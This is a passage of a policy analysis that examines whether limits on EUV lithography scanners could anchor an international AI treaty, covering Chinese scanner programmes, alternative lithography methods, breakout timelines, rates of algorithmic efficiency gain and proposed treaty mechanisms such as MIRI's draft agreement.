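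Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, interviewed two South Korean professors who see political motives behind such announcements. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thinks China may want to persuade the United States that export restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points to the pressure on state-funded projects to show results. Both explanations fit Langdao better than the Shenzhen project, because the Shenzhen staff worked under false names and the government kept quiet. Potkin's account of the Shenzhen project is therefore the stronger evidence, though it rests on anonymous sources and describes a machine that no outsider has inspected.

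### Other ways to print a chip

Some groups hope to replace ASML's light source with a particle accelerator. In a free-electron laser, magnets make a beam of fast electrons wiggle and give off intense EUV light, and one accelerator could supply several scanners. xLight, an American start-up with federal backing, wants to supply light to scanners like ASML's. If it succeeded, existing fabs could expose more wafers, but ASML's monopoly would remain. Physicists at Tsinghua University in Beijing are pursuing a related method that packs the electrons into very short bunches in a storage ring. They and German colleagues demonstrated the principle in Berlin in 2021, but that experiment was a long way from a working EUV source for a fab.

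An accelerator might help China with its weak light source, but it would not help with the mirrors, which Potkin's sources consider the bigger problem, or with the wafer stages and masks. A caption in Asia Times's account of the Shenzhen project says that Chinese scientists are using alternative methods to build EUV machines, but Asia Times gives no evidence that any of these machines has printed a chip.

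X-ray lithography uses even shorter wavelengths. Substrate, another American start-up, announced in October 2025 that it had raised about $100 million to build X-ray machines around a compact accelerator and that it aimed to make chips in its own fabs from 2028. It showed images of fine printed patterns, but printing patterns is an early step, and companies have abandoned lithography projects after getting much further.

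Nanoimprint lithography presses a patterned stamp into soft resist and hardens the resist with ultraviolet light, so it needs no projected image. Canon launched a nanoimprint machine in 2023, claimed line widths of 14 nanometres, and delivered one to a research consortium in Texas in 2024. Because the stamp touches the wafer, particles can damage it, and it then prints the same defect on every chip. Memory makers can tolerate some defects by building in spare cells, so they are more likely to adopt nanoimprint than makers of large AI processors. No chipmaker has announced volume production of advanced processors using nanoimprint.

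Technical achievements by smaller firms can have little bearing on breakout. Ahn mentions Esol, a South Korean company that makes EUV sources for inspection equipment and has used one to print a pattern, but he says this "has little significance for commercial chip production". The same caution applies to every technology in this group, none of which is likely to produce AI chips in quantity before the early 2030s, and most of which probably never will. A treaty that defined scanners by wavelength would cover X-ray and accelerator-driven machines, but not nanoimprint.

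### ASML's timetable as a yardstick

Estimates of 2028 or 2030 for a Chinese EUV machine usually refer to the first working chip. A reliable machine has to expose wafers around the clock for months with few defects. Building a fleet requires a supply chain that can produce dozens of such machines a year. ASML reached these stages at different times.

| Milestone | ASML | Years after the prototype | Same pace from a 2025 prototype |
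|---|---|---|---|
| Working prototype | 2001 | 0 | 2025 |
| First pre-production system | 2010 | 9 | 2034 |
| First production model | 2013 | 12 | 2037 |
| First system for high-volume manufacturing | 2018 | 17 | 2042 |
| Chips in a consumer product | 2019 | 18 | 2043 |
| About 275 scanners in service | start of 2026 | 25 | 2050 |

China should be faster than ASML was, because some of ASML's delays had nothing to do with the difficulty of EUV, and the Shenzhen team can recruit people who have already built such machines. One person quoted by Potkin had "no doubt" that the machine was technically feasible and was unsure only about the timeline. But ASML had the advantage of being able to buy the best available part from any Western supplier. According to The Vanguard USA, the power Langdao claims for its light source is similar to that of the first Western and Japanese sources of the late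 2000s and early 2010s. Those took until 2018 to reach 250 watts, so a Chinese source improving at the same pace would reach that power between about 2032 and 2036.

### A fast and a slow estimate

For a new EUV machine, breakout time is the sum of three periods:

breakout time = time to a first working chip + time to a reliable machine + time to build enough machines

The last period depends on how fast the machines work. If a Chinese scanner works half as fast as ASML's do in fabs, making one gigawatt of AI chips would take seven machines, and ten gigawatts would take 70.

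In the fast case, China's project meets the official target and makes a working chip by the end of 2028. Engineers then need three years to make the machine reliable, compared with the five years ASML took to get from its first production model to its first high-volume system. China ships ten machines in 2032, 20 in 2033 and 40 in 2034, which brings the fleet to 70.

In the slow case, the first working chip comes at the end of 2030, as people close to the project expect. Making the machines reliable takes another eight years, as long as ASML needed after its first pre-production system. Production starts at five machines in 2039 and rises by five each year, so the fleet passes 70 in 2043. Even this case assumes faster progress than the table of ASML's milestones. The experts in Jo's article doubt that China can develop a viable machine within ten years, a timeline that falls between the two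 cases.

The DUV route needs a different calculation, because its first chips already exist. One gigawatt of Rubin processors equals about 3.1 million H100s. If Nvidia's output doubles each year and reaches 92 million H100 equivalents in 2028, Huawei would make 1 percent of that, or 0.3 gigawatts' worth, with only Chinese memory. With the large-scale smuggling in Epoch AI's example, it would make 11 percent, or 3.3 gigawatts' worth. If Huawei's output doubled every year after 2028, it would pass ten gigawatts in 2034 with only Chinese memory and in 2030 with the smuggling.

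| Route and case | One gigawatt's worth a year | Ten gigawatts' worth a year |
|---|---|---|
| DUV, fast: smuggled memory on a large scale | 2028 | 2030 |
| DUV, slow: Chinese memory only | 2030 | 2034 |
| Chinese EUV, fast | 2032 | 2034 |
| Chinese EUV, slow | 2040 | 2043 |

On these assumptions, a state that already has a large DUV fleet could make ten gigawatts' worth of AI chips a year about four to eight years from now. Using EUV scanners it developed itself, it would need eight to 17 years. DUV scanners are therefore the nearer threat to a limit on EUV scanners, and will probably remain so for the first half of a ten-year treaty.

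The doubling after 2028 is the weakest assumption. It looks possible because Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to rise fast enough to shrink Nvidia's lead in usable high-bandwidth memory from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But wafers would also start to run short. Ten gigawatts' worth of Ascend 950s would take about 360,000 wafers a month at a yield of 20 percent, or 140,000 at 50 percent, compared with SMIC's planned 80,000 in 2027. The fast DUV case therefore requires better yields and a lot of new fab space within three years. Printing those wafers would occupy roughly 50 to 120 immersion scanners, or more if N+3 needs many extra steps. China already owns enough of these scanners, but it also needs them for other chips.

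Electricity could be another limit. Chips made on older processes use more electricity for the same work, so a Chinese data centre that matched the computing power of ten gigawatts of Rubin chips would draw much more than ten gigawatts. CNAS researchers think this is less of a concern for China than it would be for other countries, because China is building new energy sources ten times as fast as the United States.

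The estimates also assume that China's rivals keep selling it what they sell now. If ASML stopped servicing immersion scanners and memory smuggling ended, the milestones in the DUV rows would come years later. If someone stole a complete set of Zeiss's mirror-making methods, those in the EUV rows could come sooner.

### Whether denial speeds up rivals

Most specialists expect ASML's monopoly to last for some time. Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years", although Reuters revealed the prototype just eight months later. Epoch AI thinks Chinese EUV machines are unlikely before 2030, and CNAS notes that Beijing has a record of overstating its progress with chip equipment. Ahn recalls a Chinese announcement some years ago of an older type of DUV machine, but he has yet to hear of it in mass production. China's more recent immersion machines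 suggest that such programmes do eventually deliver, but in very small numbers.

Others argue that refusing to sell machines gives China a reason to build them. ASML's finance chief, Dassen, said in October 2026 that a proposed American law restricting sales of chipmaking tools would push China to make its own, The Vanguard USA reports. ASML earns a lot of money in China, so it has a financial reason to say this. But the timing offers the argument some support, since Washington began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales in 2018, and China's drive to recruit chip experts working abroad, which supplied the Shenzhen team, began in 2019.

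CNAS replies that China decided to become independent before the EUV restrictions. China had wanted its own chip industry for over a decade, and Kwang and Lee's *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* dates its main industrial plan to 2015. CNAS argues that new restrictions can no longer change that aim but can slow the work, because China has a limited number of lithography engineers. If ASML stopped maintaining the DUV machines, some of those engineers would have to keep old scanners running instead of building new ones.

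Both sides are probably partly right. Denying China EUV scanners seems to have raised the money and urgency behind its own EUV project, since no Chinese chipmaker would otherwise choose a crude domestic scanner over ASML's. It has also kept Chinese fabs from buying machines that would have given them far more capacity than the Shenzhen project can offer this decade. The breakout estimate depends on how a China with, say, 50 ASML scanners compares with one that has none but is building its own. The first could make 14 gigawatts' worth of Rubin-class chips a year at Patel's rate, as soon as it had the fabs and memory to go with the scanners. The second, in the fast case, would not reach ten gigawatts a year until 2034. ASML would neither sell nor service the second China's machines, so a treaty that relied on ASML's orders or service engineers could not limit them.

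## Checking whether a scanner limit still matters after several model generations

A limit on scanners could fail even if the parties count the machines correctly, weight the High-NA ones sensibly and face no rival supplier. Five years after signing, they might find that the permitted chips support AI systems far beyond any they had in mind. Whether a scanner limit passes the fourth test of an anchor therefore depends on how quickly developers learn to get more out of the same chips.

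### How fast the computing requirement falls

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given performance. If it triples, a training run that took 9,000 chips takes 3,000. People often confuse two rates of progress. Catch-up progress is how fast others can reproduce an existing capability with less computing power, which determines how many groups can reach a dangerous level. Frontier progress is how much better the leading models get when their computing power stays the same, which determines how far the leaders can go under a fixed limit.

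The usual figure of threefold a year goes back to work that Anson Ho of Epoch AI and others published in 2024. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the computing power required for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months across the 231 language models in that work, which date from 2012 to 2023. This is a factor of about 2.7 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, lists three sources with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and another measures the price of running models instead of the cost of training them.

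Newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale by combining their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k is the gain from more computing power and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a family share the same recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the operations needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. This result depends heavily on k. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a factor of four and the LLaMA 3.1 family a factor of 20, and the full range runs from one (no progress) to 50. When Ho and colleagues looked only at the models with the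 best methods at each date, they got a factor of nine.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Its best guess, which includes refining models after the main training run, is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers want governments to prepare restraints on AI. For each of a series of capability levels, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws a line through the models that reached that level with record-low computing power. The computing power needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. Overall, MIRI expects catch-up progress of 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent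 interval from two to 200.

Some of those lines rest on two or three models, and one implies a fall of nearly 30,000-fold a year. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* blamed the high average on two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Dropping both lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, so the critic withdrew that objection and accepted that threefold is too low for catch-up. The critic also forecast a fall of about 13-fold in the year to September 2026 for one capability level. Later models may have trained more on the tests themselves, which would inflate all such figures.

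Gundlach and colleagues produced a low estimate by retraining old model designs with and without particular innovations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result as 1.5-fold a year for small runs and 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest ones. It also notes that the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Neither estimate includes refinement after the main run, which has become a major source of gains.

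| Estimate | Fall per year | Range | Gain on fixed hardware after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest runs | 2.5 | not given | 98 |
| Ho's 2024 study | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 243 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 | 7,776 |
| Ho and colleagues, best methods | 9 | 3 to 40 | 59,049 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 | 100,000 |
| MIRI, catch-up | 20 | 2 to 200 | 3.2 million |

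The range for the 2024 study comes from a later recalculation with more data, and it is much wider than the original one.

### Five years on the same hardware

If software improvements triple what fixed hardware can do each year, the same hardware can do 3⁵ = 243 times as much after five years. A data centre with 100,000 chips could then train a model that would have taken 24.3 million of the same chips at the start. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also describes this effect as equivalent to having more hardware. After ten years the factor is 59,049, but nobody has good evidence that a rate measured over a decade of rapid investment would last through another decade under a treaty.

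A 243-fold gain in effective hardware does not make a model 243 times as capable. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the leading models gained 0.55 points a year, and better methods alone would have added about 0.3 a year at constant computing power. At the slower rate, five years would still bring about 1.5 points, nearly one and a half times the 1.05-point gap between the GPT-4 of March 2023 and GPT-5. The existing trend would bring 2.75 points. With constant computing power, the estimates range from 0.5 to 2.5 points. On the central estimate, holding training runs at a constant size would reduce the leaders' progress by a little under half.

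Holding hardware constant might set developers back more than that, because some of the measured gains appeared only as training runs grew. In Gundlach's experiments, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computing power than an older design, the LSTM, to get the same result at 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. A developer confined to small runs would have gained much less from switching. Most of the improvement in the experiments came from the transformer and from one later change in the balance between model size and training data. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, and Gundlach's team extrapolated the results to 10^23. Today's runs are larger still, so the experiments are weak evidence about them.

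*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports the same view with a different kind of evidence. It finds that the computing power used for leading models grew almost 5,000-fold over the period it covers, while methods shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times as efficient. If developers had to rely on better methods alone, progress at the frontier could slow significantly. The paper also finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much computing power as others to reach the same capability, so the less efficient firms have a lot of room to improve without new chips.

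However, Epoch AI observes that capabilities rose over the past year without much growth in the size of training runs, and attributes this mostly to better data. Developers now filter their training text, generate synthetic examples with existing models and pay specialists to write exercises. Little of this obviously depends on the size of the run. The 243-fold figure could therefore be too high for the leading developers if scale matters as much as Gundlach's experiments suggest, and it is probably too low for groups that are catching up.

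### One training run against the world's chips

A frontier training run uses a small part of the world's supply of AI chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 operations. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If training runs at a third of that speed for 90 days, each chip performs about 2.6 × 10^21 operations, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 39,000 H100s.

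Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the computing power sold so far equals more than 15 million H100s. The table compares runs of different sizes with that total, the 23 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026, and the 875,000 that one EUV scanner can support in a year of printing Nvidia's Rubin processors.

| Size of run (operations) | H100s for 90 days | Share of 15 million in stock | Share of Nvidia's 2026 output | Time for one scanner to print the chips |
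|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 39,000 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 16 days |
| 10^27 | 390,000 | 2.6% | 1.7% | 5 months |
| 10^28 | 3.9 million | 26% | 17% | 4.4 years |
| 2 × 10^29 | 77 million | 514% | 335% | 88 years |

No plausible limit on scanners could stop a training run of 10^26 operations, because a developer could use existing chips. Epoch AI reports that the largest single data centre held the equivalent of 300,000 H100s in June 2025, enough to finish the run in 12 days, and that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months.

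The last row shows where supply would start to matter. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks a run of 2 × 10^29 operations is possible by 2030 and expects it to need tens of millions of H100s, in line with the 77 million in that row, which is five times the present stock. Training runs have been growing about fivefold a year. Suppose they continue to do so from 10^26 operations at the start of 2026, while the stock starts at 15 million H100s and grows by only 23 million a year, a stricter limit than any scanner ceiling is likely to set. The largest run would then need a tenth of the stock by about the middle of 2029 and all of it early in 2031. A tenth is a realistic share for one developer, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts Google DeepMind's holdings at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5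 million H100s.

Supply limits affect the number of rivals sooner. If a leading model took 10^28 operations, 15 million H100s could train only three at once, even if they were used for nothing else. If training efficiency then improved threefold a year, matching that model three years later would take about 143,000 H100s, and the same 15 million could train 105 such models at once. A ceiling on supply can therefore keep the leading group small while doing much less to stop others from reaching the level the leaders passed a few years earlier.

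Chip supply also limits how widely people can use AI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that training a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors, while running it takes only a few. It is therefore almost impossible to prevent someone from running one copy, but running millions of copies all day takes millions of chips, whether they answer customers' questions or carry out AI research.

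Developers also need chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and models that the company never released. A developer short of chips could keep its largest training run the same size by cutting experiments, so a supply limit would probably slow its research before it reduced the size of its best model.

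### The case for a ceiling on totals

Rules on models must define what they cover, and new techniques keep moving activity outside that definition. A threshold on training can miss the computing power that models use to answer questions, a training run split among several smaller clusters, or a small model that learns from the output of a large one. A ceiling on the total supply of chips covers all of these without any change of wording, because each uses chips. It will still apply if the next generation of models uses most of its computing power in a way that nobody has thought of yet.

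Thresholds on training compute, the alternative to scanner limits, can become outdated quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations, above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. The Act allows the EU to change that number but provides no formula for doing so, while the computing power used in frontier training runs has been doubling about every six months. Experts have already recommended raising the threshold tenfold.

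Hardware and efficiency gains also multiply, so if one stops growing, its whole contribution is lost. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective computing power, which combines more chips, better chips and better methods, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate it would grow 100,000-fold in five years. If hardware stood still and methods improved threefold a year, it would grow 243-fold, about 400 times less. Even Barnett, who doubts that limits on hardware are enough, wants governments to keep the chip supply chain concentrated. He thinks tracking new chips from a few factories is considerably easier than finding those already sold.

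### How the ceiling loses its meaning

Hardware would keep improving under a scanner ceiling. ASML's plans would bring the number of EUV scanners from the 340 expected at the end of 2026 to about 755 by the end of 2030. A treaty that froze the number at 340 would cut the world's capacity to print chips in 2030 by a factor of 2.2. Algorithmic efficiency would make up that difference in about nine months if it improved threefold a year, or about four months if it improved tenfold.

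Growth in AI computing power has depended on much more than the number of scanners. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that newly added capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Part of this growth came from chipmakers giving AI a larger share of their wafers. That share may still be able to grow fourfold, which would equal about 18 months of growth at the recent rate. After that, output could rise only through faster scanners, better chips and more scanners. A freeze on scanner numbers would therefore matter far more in the 2030s, when the other sources of growth are running out, than in its first two years.

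Barnett's objection is harder to answer because it concerns small clusters. As efficiency rises, the computing power needed for a catastrophically dangerous model falls until unmonitored hardware can supply it. A ceiling on new chips does not affect the millions already in use. Barnett thinks that if one consumer graphics card were enough, governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible. Belfield supports the approach but concedes that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if methods improved significantly.

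Scarce chips could also slow the research that lets developers do more with each chip. If developers do spend 90 percent of their research computing power on experiments, a limit on chips limits how many ideas they can test. Cunningham and colleagues think this bottleneck is possible, but report that an attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental computing power was inconclusive. Epoch AI's author expects strong bottlenecks but admits that the evidence is shaky.

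This reply would fail if AI systems became good enough at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call progress self-sustaining when AI systems can speed it up without more researchers or chips, and a limit on chip supply would then no longer restrain it. They calculate that progress becomes self-sustaining if a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, and it has been rising. The estimate relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which may be too optimistic, and on one model of how research works.

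Barnett proposes restricting research that raises general AI capabilities. He argues that governments would need some restrictions of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, which would make them easier to track. But states might refuse inspections of secret programmes, and rules aimed at human researchers would achieve little once AI systems did the work. He also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, so a late restriction could not undo earlier advances.

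### Thresholds that fall on a schedule

A different remedy is to write the expected drift into the rule. Existing thresholds mostly move in the opposite direction. Belfield explains that governments meant the threshold of 10^26 operations for extra scrutiny to rise over time, so that it would catch only a few frontier models. This makes sense for a reporting duty on whoever is in the lead. A threshold meant to keep developers below a fixed level of danger has to fall as methods improve:

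threshold in year t = starting threshold ÷ (annual efficiency gain)^t

The formula gives absurd results for scanners. If the limit fell threefold each year, 340 permitted machines would become 113 after one year and one or two after five, and chipmakers could no longer supply chips for phones or ordinary computers. A limit can keep falling only if owners can comply without scrapping their equipment, as they could with a limit on the size of a training run. The ceiling on scanners would stay fixed and limit total computing power, while a separate threshold on training runs would fall as estimated efficiency rose.

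A threshold that started at 10^26 operations and fell threefold a year would reach 4 × 10^23 after five years, which about 160 H100s could complete in 90 days. If it fell tenfold a year, it would reach 10^21, which a single H100 could complete in about five weeks, so the rule would have to cover every modern AI chip in the world.

An error in the assumed rate compounds each year. If the treaty assumed threefold a year and the true rate were tenfold, developers at the threshold would after five years have about 400 times as much effective computing power as the parties intended. If the true rate were 2.5-fold, the threshold would be about 2.5 times too strict. Underestimating the rate is therefore more dangerous than overestimating it, and a cautious schedule would lower the threshold quickly at first, then more slowly if measurements allowed. Those measurements are getting harder for outsiders,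 who have only uncertain figures for the computing power behind most models released since 2024. A treaty body that received the figures in confidence could correct the rate every year.

How long such a schedule could work depends on the smallest cluster inspectors can find. If they can track clusters down to 1,000 H100s, a threshold that starts at 10^26 operations stays enforceable for a little over three years if it falls threefold a year, and for about 19 months if it falls tenfold. If they can track clusters of 100, those periods lengthen to about five and a half years and 31 months. Finding those clusters requires records of where the chips went after they left the fab, so enforcing the threshold depends on the same tracking of new production that makes scanners attractive to negotiators.

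## Choosing what states would promise about scanners

Governments that wanted to limit scanners could make promises of varying strictness. The mildest would be to declare every scanner, and the strictest would be to stop production. Between these, they could sell scanners only to members of the agreement, license each delivery, inspect what fabs print, or cap the number of scanners added each year. A stricter promise would not always reduce the supply of AI chips sooner, because some of these promises affect only scanners that ASML has not yet delivered.

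### How long a promise takes to affect chip supply

If a government blocks delivery of a scanner today, the effect on chip supply begins about a year later, because the owner would have needed months to install the scanner and a wafer can take another six months to become finished chips.

Even a complete halt to deliveries would reduce exposures only gradually. If ASML delivered nothing after the end of 2026, the 340 scanners expected by then would keep printing. Based on the average number of machines in service each year, fabs would make 11 percent fewer exposures in 2027 than ASML's plans imply, 29 percent fewer in 2028 and 51 percent fewer in 2030.

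The forum post *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage if they wanted to* argues that a European ban on exporting scanners and optics would eventually stop AI chip production, because existing machines need maintenance and spare parts. The post acknowledges uncertainty about how much they need. A ban that covered parts and service would work faster than a ban on new machines alone.

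Chips already sold would also remain in use. The existing stock and Nvidia's 2026 output together equal about 38 million H100s, enough for nine simultaneous training runs of 10^28 operations if owners used the chips for nothing else.

### Promises about who has scanners

Governments could declare every scanner within months, because so few companies own EUV scanners, and doing so would cost the makers of phones and cars almost nothing. Chipmakers might object that a list of their machines reveals their expansion plans to competitors, and a declaration would not limit anything by itself. But any later cap needs an agreed starting figure, and outside estimates of the installed base are uncertain by about 9 percent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent. Its parties exchanged inventories of their largest warships and notified each other when they replaced one.

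Selling only to members would limit where scanners go, but not how many ASML makes. A country outside the agreement would immediately lose access to new machines but keep any it already had. If Taiwan, South Korea and the United States all joined, ASML could still deliver nearly everything it plans to, with little effect on phone makers.

Taiwan is the difficult case, since most governments do not recognise it as a state and it makes most of the world's AI chips. If the rule excluded TSMC, phone and computer makers would suffer as much as AI companies. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggests copying the nuclear arrangement in which Taiwan, though not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), accepts inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

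Licensing each delivery would let officials consider the buyer, the fab and the purpose of every machine, but it would limit the total only if they refused some applications. They would have to decide on about 85 Low-NA scanners in 2027, or three every two weeks, and delays would be expensive. On Patel's figures, one scanner supports about 2,500 wafers a month at 3 nanometres. If a phone processor measures about 100 square millimetres, a wafer holds roughly 600 of them. A three-month delay to one scanner could mean up to 4.5 million fewer phone processors.

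Officials would also need criteria for refusing sales. Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten proposed in the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant that ASML's most advanced scanners be sold only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely and under democratic control. Their main target was Elon Musk's TeraFab. The test would be hard to apply to ASML's usual customers, such as TSMC, which makes chips for AI developers but does not develop leading AI models itself. Van Gerven (2026) rejects the proposal in *You can’t address AI’s risks by banning ASML’s exports* and argues that only international agreements can put meaningful guardrails on AI.

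### Promises about what fabs produce

Inspecting what fabs print would affect the scanners already running, so it could reduce the supply of AI chips within about six months, once fabs finished the wafers in progress. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that inspectors could check whether a fab stays below a maximum number of chips or makes only authorised designs. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors would need to watch fewer than 20 fabs.

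A limit on AI chips could even benefit makers of other goods, because it would free some wafer capacity for phones and laptops. Belfield cites an estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. They take up a much larger share of wafers because each chip is so large.

However, the inspectors would need a definition of an AI chip. MIRI thinks current ones are easy to recognise by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. But it concedes that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and designers would have a strong incentive to build useful AI processors that fell just outside the definition.

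Capping the number of scanners added each year would limit the growth of total capacity, but it would take years to have much effect. Much of the cost could fall on makers of other goods. AI companies can outbid phone makers for scarce wafers because scanners are a small part of the cost of a data centre.

A cap of zero would freeze the fleet at 340 scanners. If AI used about 70 of the 275 scanners in service at the start of 2026, other goods used about 205. Reserving 205 for those goods would leave AI 135, enough to make about 38 gigawatts of new chips a year, nearly twice what Patel expects the United States to add in 2026. Beyond that, each extra gigawatt would take 55,000 3-nanometre wafers from other products, enough for about 33 million phone processors. Car makers would be less directly affected, since most of the chips in a car come from older processes. But they also buy memory,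 and *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that memory prices rose about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

A production halt could cover only AI chips or close whole fabs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers a halt feasible because there are so few fabs, packaging plants, memory makers and EUV suppliers, but treats it as a worst case that good tracking should make unlikely. Halting only AI chips would free capacity for phone makers, while closing whole fabs would cut off their most advanced chips, which few other factories could make. Either way, new AI chips would stop arriving within about six months, but the existing stock would shrink only as chips wore out or became outdated, which typically takes a few years.

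### What the MIRI draft says about scanners

Article VI of the MIRI draft, on chip production, limits trade between members more tightly for AI chipmaking equipment than for AI chips. Members may sell AI chips to each other with a presumption of approval, while a technical body tracks each sale. They may transfer AI chipmaking equipment to each other only if the agreement's Executive Council approves by consensus, after considering the risk that the receiving country will divert the equipment or leave the agreement. Countries outside the agreement face a presumption of denial for both. If the technical body cannot track what a fab makes, the fab has to stop making AI chips.

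MIRI wants the stricter rule for chipmaking equipment because a country that bought the equipment could keep producing chips for many years, whereas AI chips typically last only a few. MIRI is especially worried that a country might join the agreement, build up a supply chain and then withdraw.

This reasoning is convincing for scanners, which last much longer than the chips they print. But the consensus rule could be hard for governments to accept. The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, so China could block a scanner for TSMC and the United States could block one for SMIC. Either government could hold up the other's deliveries to win concessions unrelated to AI.

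The draft defines controlled equipment as equipment that makes, tests or packages AI chips, and leaves the full list to an annex. The definition includes lithography equipment, but equipment for other advanced chips can move freely between members. An EUV scanner can make both kinds of chip, so a chipmaker could import one for phone processors and later use it for AI processors. To prevent this, the annex would have to class every EUV scanner as AI equipment, or inspectors would have to monitor the phone chip fabs too.

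The Executive Council may also limit the world's yearly output of AI chips, so that owners can replace ageing chips and expand modestly but cannot build up a large stock. The article gives no figure. Another article restricts research that advances the fabrication of AI-relevant chips, which could cover ASML's work on stronger light sources. Restricting that work would slow the rise in scanner throughput, which counting machines does not measure, but phone makers would also lose the benefit of faster scanners.

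MIRI's draft calls for monitoring AI chip production rather than banning it. Its notes mention a ban on all new AI chips as an alternative if governments could not monitor production and prevent smuggling. The notes add that a ban would sacrifice the benefits of chips that people could have used safely.

### The Pause Button and Belfield's institutions

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt training runs above a chosen size. As part of it, an international body would keep a register of equipment and materials that are critical for advanced chips, sorted into tiers:

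- **Tier 1** contains EUV and High-NA scanners, chip design software, inspection tools, equipment for implanting ions and heating wafers, and key optics and lasers such as those from Zeiss and Cymer.
- **Tier 2** contains masks, photoresists, special gases and other consumables.
- **Tier 3** contains equipment for advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory.

Listing the optics and lasers separately would also help reveal spare parts going to undeclared machines. The list is only illustrative, but it does not mention DUV immersion scanners, which SMIC uses to print Huawei's AI chips.

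Companies would have to declare transfers of the listed items. If the register did not match their inventories, the body could deny them further access to controlled components, and governments could add export controls and coordinated sanctions. Losing access to parts would be a severe penalty for any scanner owner. But governments would hesitate to impose it on TSMC, because it makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors used in AI and a large share of the world's phone chips. The threat is therefore less credible against TSMC, whose cheating would matter most, than against a small chipmaker.

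Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose quotas on AI chips, which governments would divide among their manufacturers through licences. They compare these quotas with the US Drug Enforcement Administration's yearly quotas for controlled drugs and with OPEC's coordination of oil production. The drug quotas are based on estimates of legitimate need, and officials would struggle to agree on such estimates for AI chips. OPEC is a less encouraging example because its members have often exceeded their quotas.

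Belfield describes four institutions. National regulators would oversee the largest training runs, and an International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor their work. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries would export advanced chips only to states that met the agency's safeguards. The United States, its allies and leading companies could also develop frontier AI together. The Secure Chips Agreement is relevant to scanners because it would cover the very advanced equipment needed to make state-of-the-art AI chips, as well as the chips themselves.

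He bases the agreement on the NPT and argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect. Each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three. Inspectors would therefore have fewer firms to watch, and a handful of governments could start the agreement without waiting for the rest. But because of this concentration, control over scanners would collapse if the Netherlands alone refused to take part.

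Belfield also argues that states cannot easily stockpile advanced chips, because new generations make old ones outdated within years or even months. A country that broke the rules would soon feel the loss of new supplies. Cutting off supplies would work much less well for scanners. A Low-NA machine bought today could still be printing advanced chips in the late 2030s, so a country could stockpile scanners and then ignore the threat. This supports MIRI's case for treating equipment more strictly than chips.

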